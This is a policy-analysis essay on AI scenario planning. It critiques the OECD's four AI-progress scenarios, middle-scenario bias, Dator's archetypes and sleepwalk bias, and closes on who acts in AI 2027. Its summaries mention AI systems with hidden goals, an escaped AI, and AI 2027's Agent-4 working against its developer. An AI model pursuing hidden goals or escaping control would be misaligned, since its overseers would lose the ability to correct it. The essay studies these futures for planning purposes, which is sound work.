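| Progress continues | Does long professional tasks in digital settings, within bounds that people set | 24 days | 33 |
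| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work, though robots still lag | More than a month | 43 |

Each class comes with reasons for and against it. Progress might stall if larger models stop bringing larger gains, or if training models to reason helps only with subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But a complete stall would be surprising because researchers have kept finding more efficient methods. From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Progress could continue because developers can probably keep enlarging their training runs until about 2030, when electricity supply may begin to limit them.

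The case for acceleration is that AI already helps to build AI, but the trials that Hobbs and colleagues cite had conflicting results on how much it helps. In one, developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company completed tasks 26% faster with AI assistants. In another, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up.

Hobbs and colleagues also interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their eight questions included what AI would still be unable to do reliably in 2030. The experts expected levels of performance that matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. Some also found acceleration or a halt plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities and conclude that the evidence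 is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios".

That fairly summarizes the views of nine people who disagree, but it is an easy standard to meet. Hobbs and colleagues do not specify what evidence would be enough to rule a class out, so a reader cannot tell how close any of the four came to being ruled out. Uuk and colleagues at least had written rules for grading loss of control as "implausible".

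The task lengths are simple extrapolations from 137 minutes, a figure that had been doubling every seven months. In "stalls", it doubles only once more. In "slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, in "continues" it still takes seven months, and in "accelerates" each is 10% quicker than the last. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary. If each doubling were 30% quicker instead, the AI described in "accelerates" would arrive in 2027, and if each were 3% quicker, it would arrive in 2034.

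The paper's units make the AI in its scenarios sound less capable than it is. The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. Its "24 days" are therefore 576 hours, or more than 14 weeks of work at 40 hours a week, and its "2 days" are just over one working week. An official who reads that AI in the "continues" scenario can do 24-day tasks will probably imagine about a month of a colleague's work, but the figure represents more than three months.

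### What a single line leaves out

None of the nine scores falls from one class to the next, and several rise at each step. The four scenarios are therefore four levels of one factor, and the set cannot show how that factor combines with others. For example, rapid progress might leave the best models with two companies or put them on everyone's laptop. These futures need different policies on competition and security, but both belong to "continues". Hobbs and colleagues discuss who owns and controls AI only as something that could speed up or slow down progress, not as a way the resulting futures could differ. They also mention that rapid progress could coincide with slow adoption and declining public acceptance, but they don't write a scenario about it.

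The classes describe AI in 2030 but don't specify how it gets there. AI might improve quickly until 2027 and then stop, as the paper points out, or improve steadily and reach the same level in 2030. In the first case, a labour ministry would have about three years less to prepare.

In the paper's defence, its subject is what AI will be able to do, and a department can add its own factors. Combining each of the four classes with broad or narrow access would give eight combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines AI advances with trends in talent, which is more useful to an employer than AI progress alone. A second factor helps only if it is fairly independent of the first. If access always widened as AI improved, only four of the eight combinations would remain, ordered by AI progress alone.

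Hobbs and colleagues also offer two variants of each class, and in six of these eight, AI has uneven abilities. In "Digital-Only AI", a variant of "continues", AI is good at office work but its physical skills have not improved since 2024. In "Simple Robots", a variant of "slows", AI is worse at reasoning but robots are better. Neither variant is more advanced in every respect, and they would threaten different jobs, so a labour ministry might learn more from this pair than from the four main scenarios. But many officials will read only the executive summary, which names none of the variants.

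### How the middle scenario becomes the forecast

Most organisations have an official future, the one they already assume, often without saying so. Before Shell adopted scenarios, it planned six years ahead and assumed that its business would keep growing in a familiar world. A set of three scenarios can strengthen such assumptions, although scenarios are supposed to loosen them. Readers take the middle scenario as the forecast and give the other two little weight. The middle one usually resembles what they already expected, so they become more confident in the official future.

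Peter Schwartz, who once led scenario planning at Shell, gave this warning in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. Consultants and charities have since repeated it. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* says, "Show three and people always pick the middle one." INTRAC's *Scenario thinking* (2024), a guide for development organisations, reports critics' concern that high, low and middle scenarios lead people to plan for the middle and ignore surprises. Such sets are still common, and a forecasting textbook, OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, describes best, middle and worst cases as the usual ones to present.

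A range of scenarios can also be too narrow to include a bad outcome. In the Long Now Foundation's *Scenario planning for the long term*, Schwartz recalls a meeting about Mexico at which his firm, Global Business Network, presented a good scenario, a better one and a best one. The peso collapsed two weeks later. None of the three scenarios was bad, so choosing a different one would not have helped. Schwartz blames a lack of diversity in the room, where everyone was talking to people who thought alike.

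In 2023 the economist Anton Korinek published an early set of three AI scenarios in the International Monetary Fund's magazine: business as usual, AGI within about 20 years, and AGI within about five. He labelled the middle one the baseline. A finance ministry that adopted it as its forecast would have planned for AGI in about 2043.

Expectations have changed since then. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s, between Korinek's middle and fast scenarios. The latest large survey of experts gives 2047 for a related milestone, 13 years earlier than a survey conducted a year before. Korinek's set still covers all these dates, but a plan based only on the middle scenario would already need revising.

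The warning that people given three scenarios will prefer the middle one rests mainly on practitioners' experience. A direct test would give some managers three scenarios and others four, then compare the plans they wrote. The closest experiments studied related habits, and their results fit the warning but don't show that people prefer the middle scenario. Derbyshire's participants treated "plausible" almost as "probable". Readers who do the same may rank plausible scenarios by likelihood even when the writers refuse to. Wicke and colleagues cite a 2017 study of a "scenario-dilution effect", in which a second scenario moved people's forecasts too far in the opposite direction from the first. This suggests that readers blend scenarios into one forecast.

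### Scoring best, worst and baseline cases

The Simple Scenarios Technique, which defence and security analysts often use, produces this kind of set by design and is quick to teach. Dhami and Önkal demonstrate it with a question from before the UK's 2016 referendum, about what leaving the European Union would mean for the country by 2020. The analyst lists the forces at work, chooses a few as drivers, and makes a table with columns for the best case, the worst case, the baseline and an optional extra scenario. The analyst then marks each driver with a plus or a minus in each column and turns the columns into stories.

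In the example, the worst case has a minus for all five drivers. The analyst must also delete or change any driver that does not distinguish the scenarios. Immigration fell in every scenario, so "immigration" became "effect of low immigration", which could be good or bad. This change makes the scenarios easier to tell apart, but the driver now records a judgment about low immigration instead of the level of immigration. Scenario sets built this way will tend to range from good to bad, whatever their subject.

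*Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, a Northumbria University study, compared best, worst and baseline scenarios about migration written with this technique. It assessed their completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency, and reported differences in quality between the three cases.

The study appears to be part of a larger experiment that Dhami and Önkal planned with final-year students at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student would learn one of three techniques (simple scenarios, the cone of plausibility or brainstorming) in 25 minutes, then have 75 minutes to write scenarios about a Turkish ban on Syrian refugees.

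Wicke and colleagues studied the brainstorming version and scored the scenarios on the same five criteria. A scenario rated high on relevance if it referred to at least three contexts, such as politics, the economy and security. It rated high on coherence if it contained no contradictions, medium if it had one and low if it had more. For transparency, a scenario had to trace the further effects of every outcome.

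The sister study, *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, gives the clearest result about best and worst cases. It found that a scenario's quality did not depend on whether it was a baseline, a best case or a worst case. If that holds elsewhere, readers cannot dismiss best and worst cases on the grounds that people write them less carefully. However, the scenarios that participants wrote first were more likely to rate high on relevance and transparency, so a team worried about neglecting the extremes could try writing those first.

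Like most checklist items, all five criteria apply to one scenario at a time, so they cannot reveal that a set's scenarios lie on a single line from worst to best, with a comfortable middle. Dhami and Önkal's plan included a rating for the range of each student's scenarios, from "all very similar" to "all very different". That rating would probably miss the problem too, because a best case and a worst case are very different.

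### Does "continues" become the new middle?

The OECD's set has four scenarios, so no single one is in the middle. McKinsey recommends at least four because readers without a middle scenario have to discover which way they lean. But according to the same article, managers tend to choose the one or two scenarios closest to their present experience and regard the extremes as a waste of time. In the OECD's set, the closest two would probably be "slows" and "continues". The nine experts' expectations point to the same two, which gives readers another reason to ignore the others.

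"Continues" is the better candidate for the middle case. Its total score of 33 is almost exactly halfway between 22 for "stalls" and 43 for "accelerates". Its name also makes it sound like the default, since the other three require something to change.

Events have also weakened the "stalls" scenario, at the low end of the set. Its scores for 2030 are those of late 2024, although progress in the scenario stops only after 2025. Its figure of four hours for software tasks was out of date before the paper appeared in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a researcher at METR, reports that the best model in January could already handle tasks of about five hours, and METR's figure for February was 12 hours. AI could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper describes. For software, only three of the four scenarios remain possible as written, and "continues"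 is the middle one.

The label "continues" has also become misleading. If task lengths double every seven months, they grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, though it forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If task lengths kept growing tenfold a year from 12 hours in February 2026, they would pass the "slows" figure for 2030 in September 2026 and the "continues" figure in October 2027. A ministry that plans for "continues" because it sounds like no change would therefore be assuming a sharp slowdown.

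These comparisons cover only software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its test tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. Faster progress on these tasks does not show that AI is ahead of the OECD's scenarios in robotics or social skills. The OECD could solve much of the problem by updating the starting point every year and replacing "continues" with a stated rate.

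### Three remedies

Using an even number of scenarios is the easiest way to discourage readers from settling on the middle one, but probably the least effective. If the scenarios run from best to worst, readers can still choose the two central ones or average them. And if one scenario becomes outdated or a department drops it, the set has a middle scenario again.

Names that don't imply a ranking can help a little more, though they cannot hide one that is obvious from the story. Readers who see names like "best case", "baseline", "slows" or "accelerates" can rank the scenarios before reading them. Neutral labels such as A, B, C and D would avoid this, but nobody would remember which was which. McKinsey wants names of two to four words that people will repeat, and warns against stock analysts' "bull, bear, and base". The UK government's "Open Frontier" is memorable but doesn't reveal whether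 that future is better or worse than "Slow Burn".

Mixing good and bad outcomes in every scenario removes the obvious middle case that readers might otherwise choose. In one scenario, for example, AI progress might continue and anyone might be able to download models nearly as good as the best, which would help both small firms and fraudsters. In another, progress might slow and a few companies might control the leading models, which would give workers time to retrain but keep prices high. Neither scenario is best for everyone, so readers have to consider what each would mean for them.

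This remedy requires a second factor, so it takes more work and a longer explanation. It can also make every future look tolerable. A health service preparing for a pandemic needs at least one terrible scenario with nothing good in it, because any benefit would make the test easier. Planners should therefore mix good and bad outcomes where a real trade-off exists, and keep a bleak scenario if the plan has to work in one.

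### Why planners want a baseline anyway

Planners who drop the baseline still need a reference point. A finance ministry, for example, has to put one figure for tax revenue in its budget. McKinsey argues that people who must act on scenarios deserve a specific view of the future. It recommends always identifying a base case, or at least a central case with clearly stated uncertainty. It suggests basing the plan on the most likely scenario, preparing for the others, and looking for steps that make sense in all of them.

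This is a good defence, because managers who are given no baseline will still use the official future, and nobody can criticise it if it isn't written down. The Finnish food company Fazer dealt with this by interviewing its senior managers and listing 15 assumptions they all shared. Its planners and managers then chose three or four to examine. Unum, an insurer, found its assumptions in strategy documents, board minutes and company announcements. With such a list, planners can write scenarios that directly contradict the assumptions, which a standard best case and worst case may never do.

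McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* warns against planning only for the scenario that seems most likely. The OECD's set could easily be used that way, because anyone who needs a single number from it will be tempted to take the one for "continues". The OECD presents the set as a baseline for later analysis, and it has already contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

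Sarma and colleagues advise against basing plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". They would choose scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and are hard to prepare for, especially if nobody has prepared for them. They take defence planning as their model, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that tools built for difficult scenarios often work well in easier ones.

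They offer this last point as a lesson of experience, but it holds better for some measures than others. A team that can test new AI models within days would be useful whether progress slows or accelerates. A large retraining programme would mostly waste money if AI never displaced the workers it was meant for. Planning for hard scenarios therefore makes most sense where the preparation is cheap or easy to reverse. A department still needs some idea of likelihood before it spends heavily on measures that are neither.

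Sarma and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance on signs that a plan needs reassessment. One is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks without help, which in their view would undermine scenarios where AGI is a long way off. On the OECD's scale, such projects fall between "slows", with tasks of just over one working week, and "continues", with tasks of more than 14 working weeks. A department could keep "slows" as its baseline for now and write down that it will replace that baseline once AI can complete such projects.

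## Four generic futures as a test for missing AI scenarios

The measures of coverage used so far all start from a list of factors, so they can't reveal a future that depends on something missing from the list. Planners can address this by comparing a scenario set with archetypes, which are generic types of future that recur across many sets. One of the most popular lists of archetypes, from the futurist Jim Dator, has four types: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation.

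### How Dator arrived at four types

Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, recalls that he first believed good data and models would reveal the one true future, but he kept finding forecasts that contradicted each other, although each made sense given its premises. Some described a rich post-industrial society, others exhausted resources, and others a fully automated world without work. So he began to study the forecasts themselves, which he calls images of the future.

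At the University of Hawaii, he collected these images from company and government plans, politicians' statements, laws, opinion polls, science fiction, his own students and the closing chapters of books. After considering many ways to organise them, he decided that they fell into four groups. The examples below come from an exercise about space travel that he used with students in Strasbourg.

| Type | What defines it | Example |
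|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Governments, schools and companies all work to keep the economy growing | Global corporations run a rich, urban world with a huge underclass |
| Collapse | Society falls to a lower level of development or dies out, from any cause | After terrorism and environmental damage, the rich live in walled cities during a long depression |
| Discipline | People organise life around values they rank above growth, or because growth cannot last | Small self-sufficient communities trade only to stay on good terms |
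| Transformation | Technology changes all life, including human beings | Artificially intelligent beings do almost all the work, and humans are one intelligence among many |

Dator regards continued growth as the official future of all modern governments. His four types are not high, medium and low versions of one story, because each type makes different assumptions about how the world works. By that standard, the OECD's four speeds of AI progress are versions of one story. He also rejects best and worst cases, since every future has winners and losers, and some people would welcome a collapse that ended the "rat-race". A set may contain more than four scenarios, but he wants every type to appear at least once.

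Some of his claims go further than his evidence. He writes that images fall into four piles "and no more", but makes exceptions for images in which nothing ever changes and for the belief that the future is in God's hands. He gives no counts and no sorting rules, so nobody can repeat the work. He also says that all four types are equally probable in the long run, without explaining why.

### What later studies found

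Fergnani and Song (2020) write in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films* that planners widely use Dator's types but that nobody has rigorously tested them. Of the studies that come closest to a test, only theirs derived its types from data.

Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012), in *Scenario Archetypes*, examined whether they could reuse existing scenarios in research on British cities instead of writing new ones. They found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011, read the narratives of more than 160, and sorted those into six types taken from the Global Scenario Group, an international team formed in 1995. The study therefore shows that many scenarios can fit these types, but not that someone starting from the scenarios would arrive at the same six. Some scenarios fitted because their writers had built on the group's work. The study also doesn't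 show how many scenarios would fit none of the types, because it sorted only about a third of those it found.

Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, also took their types as given. They used text-analysis software to extract material for each of Dator's four types from documents about the future, then turned that material into full scenarios. They tried this on the future of work and found that it saved a lot of time, but a method that starts with four types can't reveal a fifth.

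For *The six scenario archetypes framework* (2020), Fergnani and Song examined 140 science-fiction films set in the future. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand, and found six types. Cherryflava's *Science fiction can help us explore the future better* quotes their definitions. The next table roughly matches the three lists.

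| Dator | Global Scenario Group | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Market Forces; Policy Reform | Growth and Decay |
| Collapse | Breakdown; Fortress World | Wasteworlds; Disarray |
| Discipline | New Sustainability Paradigm; Eco-Communalism | The Powers That Be |
| Transformation | No match | Inversion |
| No match | No match | Threats and New Hopes |

The lists overlap most on growth and collapse, although the film-based list has two types of collapse. In "Wasteworlds", a catastrophe has already wrecked the planet, while in "Disarray", crime, war or disease wears society down without such a catastrophe.

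They agree less on discipline. In the Global Scenario Group's versions, people choose to consume less or to live in small communities, whereas in "The Powers That Be" a dictatorship imposes order after a catastrophe. The absence of voluntary discipline from the films is weak evidence against Dator, because films need conflict and a contented society that chose to live modestly would provide little of it.

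Transformation is the type that matters most for AI, and the lists differ in how they treat it. The Global Scenario Group has no equivalent. Hunt and colleagues summarise an earlier review of 124 scenarios that included a "high-tech optimist" group of 21, none of which matched the Global Scenario Group's types. Hunt and colleagues argue that technology doesn't need a separate type because it plays a part in all the others. The films do have an equivalent, "Inversion", but in it something superior outpaces or subjugates humanity, whereas Dator's transformation is a future its supporters welcome.

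"Threats and New Hopes" does not fit any of Dator's four generic futures. In it, life is much as it is now, but a catastrophe is approaching and governments work together to prevent it.

### Sorting the AI scenarios

Dator's types describe whole societies, so this table sorts the AI scenarios by what happens to society rather than to AI. The two endings of a Centre for Future Generations scenario have separate rows if they fit different types, or the same type for different reasons. The last column names a second type where a reasonable reader could disagree with the first.

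| Scenario | Type | Reason | Also arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Slow Burn | Continued growth | AI improves slowly and the economy stays familiar | Discipline, because laws and attitudes limit what AI may do |
| UK: Open Frontier | Continued growth | Cheap models spread, and so does misuse, but institutions survive | |
| UK: Augmented Growth | Continued growth | AI makes workers more productive | |
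| UK: Transformation Economy | Continued growth | AI replaces many workers, but companies and markets still run the economy | Transformation |
| UK: Take-Off | Transformation | AI outperforms experts and has hidden goals of its own | |
| OECD: Progress stalls | Continued growth | AI remains a tool that people have to check | |
| OECD: Progress slows | Continued growth | AI is a useful assistant | |
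| OECD: Progress continues | Continued growth | AI does long tasks within limits that people set | |
| OECD: Progress accelerates | Transformation | AI matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work | Continued growth, because the scenario describes AI and not society |
| Centre: Plateau, "A bright winter" | Continued growth | AI becomes an ordinary tool after an investment crash | |
| Centre: Plateau, "Decentralised mayhem" | Continued growth | Cyberattacks do great damage, but governments and markets recover | Discipline, because governments ban some open models |
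| Centre: Big AI | Continued growth | A few companies grow rich by selling AI agents | Transformation |
| Centre: Diplomacy | Discipline | An escaped AI system brings governments together | Continued growth, if cooperation only makes AI safe enough to expand |
| Centre: Arms race, ending in war | Collapse | The US and China fight over Taiwan | Continued growth, if the war stays limited |
| Centre: Arms race, ending in balance | Continued growth | Rival blocs coexist | Transformation, because AI speeds up its own development |
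| Centre: Take-off | Transformation | AI automates AI research | |

Eleven of the 16 entries are continued growth, three are transformation, one is collapse and one is discipline. Half of the placements are open to dispute, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Discipline would still have only three entries if every dispute were settled in its favour. Collapse can't have more than one entry, and continued growth can't have fewer than six, however the disputes are settled.

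The centre's set is the only one that might include all four types. The UK set has no collapse scenario, and has a discipline scenario only if "Slow Burn" counts as one. The OECD's set has neither type.

The name "Transformation Economy" could mislead someone sorting scenarios quickly. Dator's transformation type requires a change in what human beings are or in their place in the world, so losing a job to AI would not be enough, even though it would transform a person's life. A market dominated by two American companies is closer to the growth future in his space exercise, where corporations are the real rulers.

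### A society that chooses less AI

None of the three possible discipline scenarios starts with a society that could have safe, capable AI but decides it wants less. In "Slow Burn", progress has slowed anyway. In "Diplomacy", governments react to a dangerous system. In "Decentralised mayhem", the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. This changes who can distribute AI but doesn't limit how much people use it, and companies soon release more powerful closed models.

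The centre came close to writing such a future. In "Plateau", guests at dinner parties argue about whether automating everything improves life or only speeds up consumerism, and European policymakers question whether AI's energy use fits their climate targets. Neither ending develops these doubts into a decision to use less AI. The centre warns in its summary that many people underestimate how strongly society might resist the changes AI brings.

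Suppose that by 2030, AI can teach and diagnose as well as most professionals. A country votes to reserve teaching, nursing and court judgments for people, and accepts higher taxes and slower growth in return. Its government would be carrying out its citizens' wishes, whereas in the health service example for the UK set, capable AI went unused because of obstacles that a government would try to remove.

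The department considering a licence for AI developers would learn from this scenario that it would have no power to keep a perfectly safe system out of schools if the law allowed it to refuse a licence only on safety grounds. No other scenario in the table raises that problem directly.

Environmental planners seem to write discipline futures much more readily. In Hunt and colleagues' table, the two types closest to discipline contain more than 30 named scenarios, partly because many of those sets were about sustainability, where consuming less is an obvious option. It is an option for AI too, but the three AI sets are mostly about how fast AI will improve, who will control it and whether it will be safe.

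### A collapse that AI did not cause

The only collapse in the table comes from a war at the end of an AI arms race. Dator's list of causes of collapse includes pandemics, earthquakes, invasion, exhausted resources and a failure of will. "Plateau" includes a trade war and a likely American recession, but they matter mainly because they make data centres more expensive and frighten investors.

A useful addition would be a scenario in which a financial crash or a pandemic hits a country whose hospitals and tax offices already depend on AI. The companies that run the models might go bankrupt, or the country might lose access to data centres abroad. A department that had tested its licence only against AI accidents might never have asked who would keep a licensed model running if its developer failed.

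For most of his career, Dator found that clients did not want to consider collapse, especially of their own organisation, and that many futurists left it out to please them. Hunt and colleagues matched only three of their more than 160 scenarios to "Breakdown", and suggest that people may avoid it because it is the world they would least like to think possible. They add that a society might have collapsed too completely to be a useful test of anything. This objection is fair for scenarios in which civilisation ends, but a government would still have many decisions to make in a severe depression.

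### When an empty type is not a gap

A small set of scenarios will often miss a type by chance. If each of five scenarios were equally likely to belong to any of the four types, all four types would appear about 23% of the time (in 240 of the 1,024 possible arrangements). With four scenarios, the figure is 9%. An empty type is a reason to look for a missing future, but it doesn't show that the writers avoided that type.

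The time frame matters too. Dator normally looks 20 to 50 years ahead, and he claims the four futures are equally probable only in the long run. The AI scenarios end by 2030 or 2032. A society can decide to restrict AI in that time, but it is less likely to collapse or to reorganise itself around new values. Leaving out collapse is therefore easier to justify in scenarios for 2030 than in scenarios for 2050.

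Some gaps are also outside a scenario set's scope or already covered by other scenarios. The OECD set out to describe what AI will be able to do, so a general economic collapse is outside its subject. A health ministry that already has pandemic scenarios could combine one with an AI scenario instead of having the AI team write another. It should check that somebody does combine them, because the AI and pandemic plans can each look sound while relying on the same staff or data centre.

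### What the four types can hide

A set can include all four types and still leave out something important about AI. Dator collected images of the future that people already held, and put almost everything to do with advanced AI into transformation, along with space settlement and genetic engineering. A future in which AI serves people faithfully and one in which it rules them would both count as transformation. A set that included the first but not the second could therefore pass the check, even though the difference between them is central to AI safety.

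The film types help here. "Inversion" picks out futures in which humans lose their dominant position, and "Threats and New Hopes" fits "Diplomacy", where governments unite against a common danger, better than anything on Dator's list. But film-makers also draw on old fears. A future in which people gradually hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back has no alien invasion or obvious enemy, and could easily pass for continued growth until late in the story.

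The opposite problem is that the types are so broad that almost any scenario fits somewhere. For example, one of Dator's own space futures has the United States severely restricting individual rights and promoting common values derived from the Bible. He counts it as continued growth, but a society organised around religious values also fits his definition of discipline.

Later users have made the definitions broader still, so that they suit any topic. In the version given in *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being*, discipline becomes "new equilibrium", in which the current system is challenged and has to change to regain its balance. "Decentralised mayhem" fits that definition and ends with a "new digital equilibrium". With the broader wording, a reviewer could count the third type as covered even though nobody in the scenario has chosen to live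 with less AI.

The result also depends on which system the reviewer considers. *Evolution of framework foresight part 5 archetypes* applies the types to a single topic, such as automated vehicles, treated as a system. If the system is the AI industry rather than society, "A bright winter" could count as a collapse, because AI shares plunge and many start-ups close. A reviewer who switched between the industry and society could find a scenario for every type without adding a new one.

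These are familiar problems with typologies. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, warns that their categories may leave gaps and overlap, and that people may start to treat them as real things. Hunt and colleagues listed several scenarios under two types each. The climate panel's B1 storyline, for example, appears under both "Policy Reform" and "New Sustainability Paradigm". Reviewers can reduce the problem by fixing the definitions and the level before they sort, having two people sort separately, and recording disputed placements. Types with only disputed entries, like discipline and collapse in the table above, deserve nearly as much attention as empty ones.

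### Why the check is worth doing

There is still a good case for the check despite these faults. It takes an afternoon, and it can expose omissions that no analysis of the chosen factors would find. The UK set could include all 60 pairings of its six factors without containing a pandemic, because none of the factors concerns health. The centre's staff dropped a Chinese blockade of Taiwan from their list of factors, and so lost a possible cause of collapse before they had any combinations to screen. Someone looking for a collapse scenario would have had a reason to restore it.

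The check relies on Dator's list rather than the factors, so it will not reveal a future missing from both. Using the film types as well takes little extra work and draws on different material, though Fergnani and Song knew Dator's work when they developed them.

Dator's rule that no type may be left out is too strict for a set of four scenarios with a narrow purpose. It would force the OECD to replace two of its scenarios about the speed of progress with futures outside its subject. A more sensible rule would require writers to give a written reason for each type they omit. Readers could then challenge a reason such as a short time frame, and writers would be embarrassed to publish that they omitted a type because their client would not like it.

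If the writers can't find a good reason, they can use the type to draft the missing scenario. Dator calls this deductive forecasting, in which the planner starts with a generic future and works out what it would mean for a particular topic. In the project described in *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health*, the team split into four groups, and each drafted a scenario of 400 to 600 words for one type. Each group considered all eight drivers and selected the ones that would matter most in its future. The UK office could use its six factors in the same way to draft a scenario in which society chooses to limit AI. An obvious starting point would be high capability, high security and low adoption, and the group would then have to explain why people chose to limit AI.

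## Actors who fail to respond in AI 2027 and other AI scenarios

A scenario in which people see a disaster coming and let it happen has to explain why, just as one in which people choose to limit AI does, but readers rarely ask for that explanation. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Schubert (2016) argued that predictions of disaster often show "sleepwalk bias", meaning that they underestimate how much people will do to avert it.

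A scenario can pass every check described so far, with possible technology and consistent factors, and still work only if governments and companies do nothing for years.

### Why forecasters expect people to sleepwalk

Schubert's examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would not act to avert a revolution. Schubert also cites forecasts of environmental disaster and exhausted resources, and the fear that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. He thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

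He suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. Someone who mixes up the two will sound too pessimistic as a forecaster.

Blurring the difference between "disaster will follow if nobody acts" and "disaster will follow" can be useful to the person making the prediction. People know that somebody will probably act, so the first claim is easy to ignore. The second is more alarming and may prompt the action that proves it wrong. Schubert calls such predictions self-defeating.

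He does not claim that people always wake up in time. After readers commented, he added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it.
- They can observe it, but other concerns seem more urgent, especially to voters.
- Conflict gets in the way, or everyone waits for somebody else to pay.
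- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

The first three make it harder to notice the danger in time, and the last two make it harder to do anything about it. Schubert guesses that forecasters pay too little attention to these differences, which would lead them to underestimate sleepwalking sometimes but overestimate it more often.

### Disasters that came anyway

One commenter replied with examples of disasters that people failed to prevent. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, and diplomats did not stop it. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, but the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders assumed that the authorities had solved the problem of recessions. Schubert answered that such disasters do not refute his claim, which is about how often people expect sleepwalking compared with how often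 it happens.

That is a fair reply, but it also shows that the argument lacks a proper test. Another commenter pointed out that such a test would need a representative sample of predictions and their outcomes, which would be hard to collect. Schubert's examples are all disasters that did not happen, and this commenter thought climate change was one that had happened despite the warnings. Others disputed a similar list by the cartoonist Scott Adams. The Cold War, for instance, ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, so it is a poor example of people foreseeing a disaster and finding a way to avoid it.

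Even with a good sample, nobody can rerun 1999 without the Y2K repairs to see how much would have failed. The sample also couldn't include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a good reason to check a scenario for missing responses, but readers can't use it to work out how much to lower the estimated risk.

### A warning is one branch of a forecast

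Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody responds and a 20% chance if people do. If there is an 80% chance that they respond, the overall risk is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%

A scenario that shows only the branch in which actors fail to respond can be an excellent warning. But a reader who takes it for a forecast will believe the risk is 60%, more than twice the true figure.

Publishing a forecast can also change the risk. Suppose the risk is 60% without a response and 20% with one, and the chance of a response equals the risk the forecaster announces. Announcing 60% lowers the risk to 36%, but announcing 36% makes a response less likely, and the risk rises to about 46%. According to a comment on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, there is usually a forecast that stays accurate once announced, which here is about 43%. But if the government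 acts only when the announced risk is above 50%, no forecast is accurate, because announcing more than 50% lowers the risk to 20% and announcing 50% or less leaves it at 60%.

The post recommends publishing both conditional figures, 60% without a response and 20% with one. Different assumptions about the response also help to explain why experts disagree so widely about AI. An expert who says 60% and one who says 20% may agree about the technology and differ only in what they assume governments will do. Sarma and colleagues want conditional forecasts because officials cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change that chance.

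### Who acts in *AI 2027*

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and become far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and colleagues revised the story after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge the scenario as a forecast. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for these events, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

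Many people in the story respond to what is happening:

| Date | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Chinese government | Starts to nationalise AI research under the leading Chinese company, DeepCent |
| February 2027 | US President | Decides against nationalising OpenBrain but adds security requirements; after China steals a model, authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent |
| July 2027 | Rival American companies | Push for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain, too late to succeed |
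| August 2027 | White House | Tightens chip exports, wiretaps OpenBrain's staff, and asks for plans to attack Chinese data centres and to deal with an AI that escapes control |
| August 2027 | Chinese government | Seeks an arms control treaty, but gets nowhere with US diplomats |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's safety team | Finds signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks leaders to stop using it |
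| October 2027 | A whistleblower, Congress and foreign governments | The press publishes the warning, Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause |
| October 2027 | White House | Sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain |

Hardly anyone in AI 2027 ignores AI, but most of the American government's measures are meant to beat China, and only a small group of officials plans for an AI that its developers cannot control.

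Four of Schubert's five conditions also apply. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but inconclusive. DeepCent is only two months behind, so neither side wants to stop alone, and making the AI safe turns out to be harder than OpenBrain thought. The fifth condition, a lack of public attention, does not apply, since 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. By Schubert's own reasoning, a failure to respond is fairly believable here.

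Some readers even think the government in the story is too capable. A commenter on *AGI probably not 2027* found the executive branch's foresight implausible, but admitted that anger about US tariffs might be clouding their judgement.

### Two endings from one vote

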